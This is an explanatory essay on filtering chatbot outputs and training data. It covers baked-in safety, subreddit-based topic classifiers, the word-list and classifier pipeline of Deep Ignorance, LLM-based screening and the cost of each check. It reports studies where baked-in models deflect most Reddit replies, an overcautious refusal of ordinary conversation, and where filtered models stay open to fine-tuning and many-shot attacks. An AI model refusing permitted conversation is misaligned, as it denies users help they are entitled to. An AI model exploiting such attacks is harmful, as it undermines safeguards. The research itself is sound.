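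Changing the subject is also a poor way to handle some sensitive messages. Suggesting an unrelated topic, such as Cheetos, would be a terrible response to someone who talks about harming themselves. The researchers didn't study how a chatbot should respond in that case.

An output filter can improve safety in a real product too. In the Chai study, Lu and colleagues found that adding one raised the chatbot's average safety score, as measured by an automatic classifier, from 45.7% to 62.2%. It also brought more users back.

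### Training the model to change the subject

A separate classifier needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* therefore also tests a method called "baked-in" safety. This method runs the classifier over the training data and, wherever the classifier flags the last message or the reply, replaces the reply with an invitation to change the subject. The model still trains on abusive messages but learns a harmless response to them.

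This raised the share of acceptable replies to hostile users to 75.6%, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier checked messages directly. The model also became very cautious with Reddit threads. The classifier flagged only 0.9% of its replies, but the model changed the subject 66.1% of the time. A version trained this way from the start did so 97.2% of the time, which would make it useless as a companion on Reddit.

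A developer can adjust this by changing how often the model sees the altered examples. When the model saw a third as many, it changed the subject in 29.3% of its replies to Reddit threads, and the classifier flagged 3.3%. Both versions rarely changed the subject in polite conversations, so a developer who tested only those would miss the problem.

### Using Reddit's own labels

The topic classifier in the table uses subreddits as training labels instead of excluding them. Facebook's researchers collected lists of subreddits about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual or otherwise NSFW material, mostly from posts by Reddit users who had compiled them. They labelled each thread from these subreddits with its subreddit's subject and threads from every other subreddit as safe. They then trained the classifier to predict the label from the text, so that it could recognise these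 subjects in conversations outside Reddit.

To test it, they asked pairs of paid workers to discuss the sensitive subjects.

| Subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Religion | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Drugs | 89.0% | 79.7% |
| Medical advice | 82.4% | 70.8% |
| NSFW and relationships | 77.7% | 32.1% |

The last result is probably poor because the workers talked about dating, while the NSFW subreddits contained quite different material. Another weakness in the labels may help explain why the classifier missed 29% of the medical messages. The invented thread about a sore knee comes from a subreddit for runners, which wouldn't be on a list of medical subreddits, so the classifier would be trained on the ibuprofen advice as an example of safe conversation.

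Facebook's ordinary safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of these sensitive messages, so a developer who wants to keep a chatbot away from medical advice needs a separate check for it, however good the check for insults is. But the topic classifier was the only check in the table that made Blender significantly less engaging when used alone, presumably because people like talking about politics and their health.

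The socialbot Tartan's classifier, which learned from the "controversiality" scores in four years of Reddit data, was less successful. It was 80% accurate on comments held back for testing, but much less useful in practice (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, *Tartan*, 2018).

Larionov and colleagues found that what counts as controversial depends heavily on the subreddit. Praise for the PlayStation may be controversial in a forum for Nintendo fans, but it would offend almost nobody talking to a smart speaker. They still couldn't train an effective classifier when they used only general subreddits. Subreddit names probably worked better for Facebook because they indicate a conversation's topic, such as religion, which doesn't change with the audience as votes do.

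### A word list as the first pass

More recent research has tested filters on the huge web datasets used to train general language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a word list only to choose which documents to send to a classifier.

The researchers started with 15,231 scientific papers on the dangerous subjects. A language model picked out technical terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text, then checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in the dangerous ones. This left 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly".

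About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went through a small classifier. In tests, the word list caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were dangerous. Amazon's list of offensive words had high precision but low recall. It missed more because people can insult a stranger without swearing, while it is hard to explain how to modify a virus without technical terms.

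O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and others on filtered data. In this table, the "final stage" is the last part of training, which used more scientific text and more examples of instructions. Guessing would get 25% of the dangerous questions right.

| Filter | Removed from the final stage | Dangerous biology questions right | Average on general tests |
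|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 9.4% | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list alone, then both filters in the final stage | 5.0% | 34.0% | 57.9% |

In both filtered models, the word list alone also removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage. Adding the classifier in the final stage nearly halved the removals there without making the filter less effective. The higher general score in the last row comes mostly from one test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, so it is better evidence that filtering did no visible harm than that it helped. These were fairly weak models, and a stronger one might lose abilities that these tests don't measure.

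The filtered models also strongly resisted relearning the dangerous material during further training on about 300 million tokens of it. But they could still answer a question when given a passage containing the answer, as happens in an answer engine.

Preparing both filters and running them throughout took 0.83% as many calculations as training a model, but the share of machine time was larger. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 120 chip-days, compared with about 650 chip-days to train one model. However, a developer can reuse the filtered data for several models.

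Large companies also filter their pretraining data but tell outsiders much less about it. O'Brien and colleagues list public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others about removing harmful content. They find that none gives precise details of what the company removed, how much, by what method or how well the filtering worked.

### Offensive speech is harder to filter out

The evidence so far suggests that the same approach is much less effective at making models polite. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic and other harmful text from the training data of models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. After further safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than the unfiltered ones.

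O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on the models from the first study. The filtered versions weren't consistently better at resisting further training intended to make them misbehave. They were also vulnerable to prompts that began with several examples of the unwanted behaviour.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn knowledge and behaviour from training data in different ways. Details of a laboratory technique appear in relatively few documents, and a model that has never seen them can't easily work them out. But a model can insult someone without any precise facts, as long as it knows what "fat" and "ugly" mean and has seen people describe one another. The researchers present this explanation as speculation, and the studies also differ in their models and attacks. Still, it fits the case of DialoGPT, whose offensive replies consisted almost entirely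 of ordinary words.

Harmful text can also be rewritten instead of deleted. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025) includes instructions for a language model to rewrite a harmful text as a conversation between a parent and a child of about 12. The parent has to keep the original ideas but rephrase the harmful parts and explain why they are sensitive. Each sentence must also be safe to read out of context.

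Applying this method to a racist comment on Reddit would keep the subject of racism in the training data, as Schlesinger and colleagues wanted. It would also cost much more than deleting the comment, because a language model has to write a new text each time. A model that learned about racism only from patient parents might also adopt their tone.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) argues for putting more toxic text into the training data so that the developer can control toxicity better later.

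The argument depends on how a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. A model trained on plenty of abusive text may represent abuse as a distinct pattern in those numbers, which a developer can find and weaken while the model generates a reply. In a model trained on very little, the pattern may overlap with those for slang, anger or talk about minorities, so weakening it would also damage harmless replies.

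*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* tests the same idea more simply. The researchers labelled training examples by style, so that a model trained on Reddit could learn what calm and hostile replies looked like. When they asked for hostile replies to Reddit threads, the classifier flagged 81.4% of them. Learning to be hostile didn't stop the model from being calm on request, since the classifier flagged 3.8% of replies when they asked for calm ones, compared with 16.1% when they used no label.

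In the same experiment, the label worked on ordinary Reddit threads but gave no protection against people who were trying to provoke the model. In the hostile test, 60.0% of the calm model's replies were acceptable, compared with 62.2% when the researchers asked for no particular style.

There are other reasons for caution about adding toxic text. The method makes a model safer only if someone applies the control, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove or reverse it. A result from a small model may not hold for a large one, which is trained on far more abuse in total even if the proportion is the same. A developer who uses Reddit already has plenty of toxic text, so the practical question is how much of it to keep. Li and colleagues' argument is a reason to keep some of it, but it doesn't justify leaving the data unfiltered and doing nothing afterwards.

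Other researchers have added wholesome text to the usual training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text of this kind improved a model's alignment, only marginally affected its general abilities, and did not obviously require special filtering. Adding text can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology documents into their training data, hoping to make their models more ignorant, but the models often did better on the dangerous questions.

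### Three filters in a row

A recent experiment on Reddit shows how the old filters can work alongside a language model. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small awards to see whether praise from a bot or an apparent human changed their behaviour. They weren't building a chatbot, but they had to find sensitive posts among thousands of ordinary ones to avoid sending a cheerful automatic message to someone who had just written about a death in the family.

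They first drew up a very strict allowlist of subreddits. They started with the 250 largest and removed those centred on pictures or videos, those on specialist subjects and those on sensitive topics such as politics and mental health. Twelve remained, including r/LifeProTips, r/personalfinance and r/science.

The researchers then used a dictionary of sensitive words to remove some of the posts and comments from these subreddits. They gave the rest to GPT-4 and asked it whether each text dealt with mental health, trauma, personal loss, serious illness or another issue that needed careful handling, with a yes or no answer and a brief reason.

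Oda and colleagues added the third step because a language model can recognise a subject that a text only implies. In an invented example, a user of r/personalfinance asks, "How do I take my wife's name off the joint account? I still can't open her wardrobe." The subreddit is respectable and no single word is alarming, but most readers would understand that the user's wife has died.

Several problem cases still got through the filters, and the researchers removed them before analysing 2,442 posts and comments. They don't report how many problem cases each filter caught or how many harmless texts it rejected. False alarms hardly mattered to them, because Reddit had plenty of other posts. In training data, the same filters would remove nearly everything people write about grief and illness. GPT-4 also saw each text without the thread around it, so it could have missed a comment such as "Same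 here, last spring" under a post about a miscarriage.

How the filters are combined matters as much as which ones are chosen. Oda and colleagues used their dictionary to reject texts, then had GPT-4 check everything that remained. O'Brien and colleagues used their word list to accept documents, so their classifier checked only the ones the list had flagged. The second arrangement saves far more work, but it can't catch anything the word list misses. A list with 98% recall misses only 2% of what it should flag, whereas Amazon's list of offensive words would let about three-quarters of the sensitive utterances through without a check by the classifier.

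A developer who wants to filter insults should therefore use the list as Oda and colleagues did. The list can reject the few comments that contain an unmistakable slur, but another method has to check the rest.

### What each check costs

The error rates in this table come from tests described earlier, which used Amazon's socialbot conversations for the blacklist and the small classifier, and Reddit posts about AI for the language model. The rates show typical strengths and weaknesses but aren't a basis for ranking the language model against the other two.

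| Check | Work for each comment | Offensive items missed | Flagged items that were harmless | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subreddit exclusion | Compare one name | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | The list, if published |
| Word blacklist | Look up each word | 75% | Under 1% | The list, if published |
| Small classifier | Run a small neural network | 8% | 10% | Its scores and training examples |
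| Large language model | Run a much larger network | 21% | 27% | Its instructions and stated reasons |

The first two checks cost practically nothing. For the small classifier, a rough estimate comes from the filtering run in *Deep Ignorance*, which covered about 500 million documents. At a hypothetical $2 an hour for each chip, that run would cost about a thousandth of a cent per document. This figure depends on a word list that left the classifier fewer than one document in ten to check.

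Filtering with a large language model costs more. Suppose a comment and the instructions for judging it come to 300 tokens, at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. Checking one comment would cost 0.03 cents, which is trivial for a chatbot's output filter. Checking all 727 million of PolyAI's pairs would cost about $218,000, which a large company could afford but most university teams couldn't. Excluding subreddits first would reduce the bill.

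A language model's stated reason helps a person review its decision, but it may not be what produced that decision. The developer may also have to send users' text to another company, as Oda and colleagues did with OpenAI. They considered this acceptable partly because OpenAI already trains its models on Reddit data.

Word blacklists still have advantages. In Facebook's experiments, blocking listed words in the decoder was the only method that eliminated them in both Reddit threads and polite conversations. The baked-in models still used one occasionally. If a chatbot must never produce a few dozen particular slurs, a short list in the decoder is the surest way to prevent them, and it will rarely block a harmless reply. When a new slur appears, the developer can add it in a minute, while a classifier may need new examples and more training.

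A blacklist is also the easiest of these filters to dispute. O'Brien and colleagues printed a random sample of 100 terms from their list of dangerous biology, which includes "microcephaly", a condition in which a baby's head is much smaller than expected. The filter acts only when a page contains at least two listed terms, but a page about microcephaly for worried parents could easily contain a second. A doctor could point this out after reading the sample, without knowing anything about neural networks.
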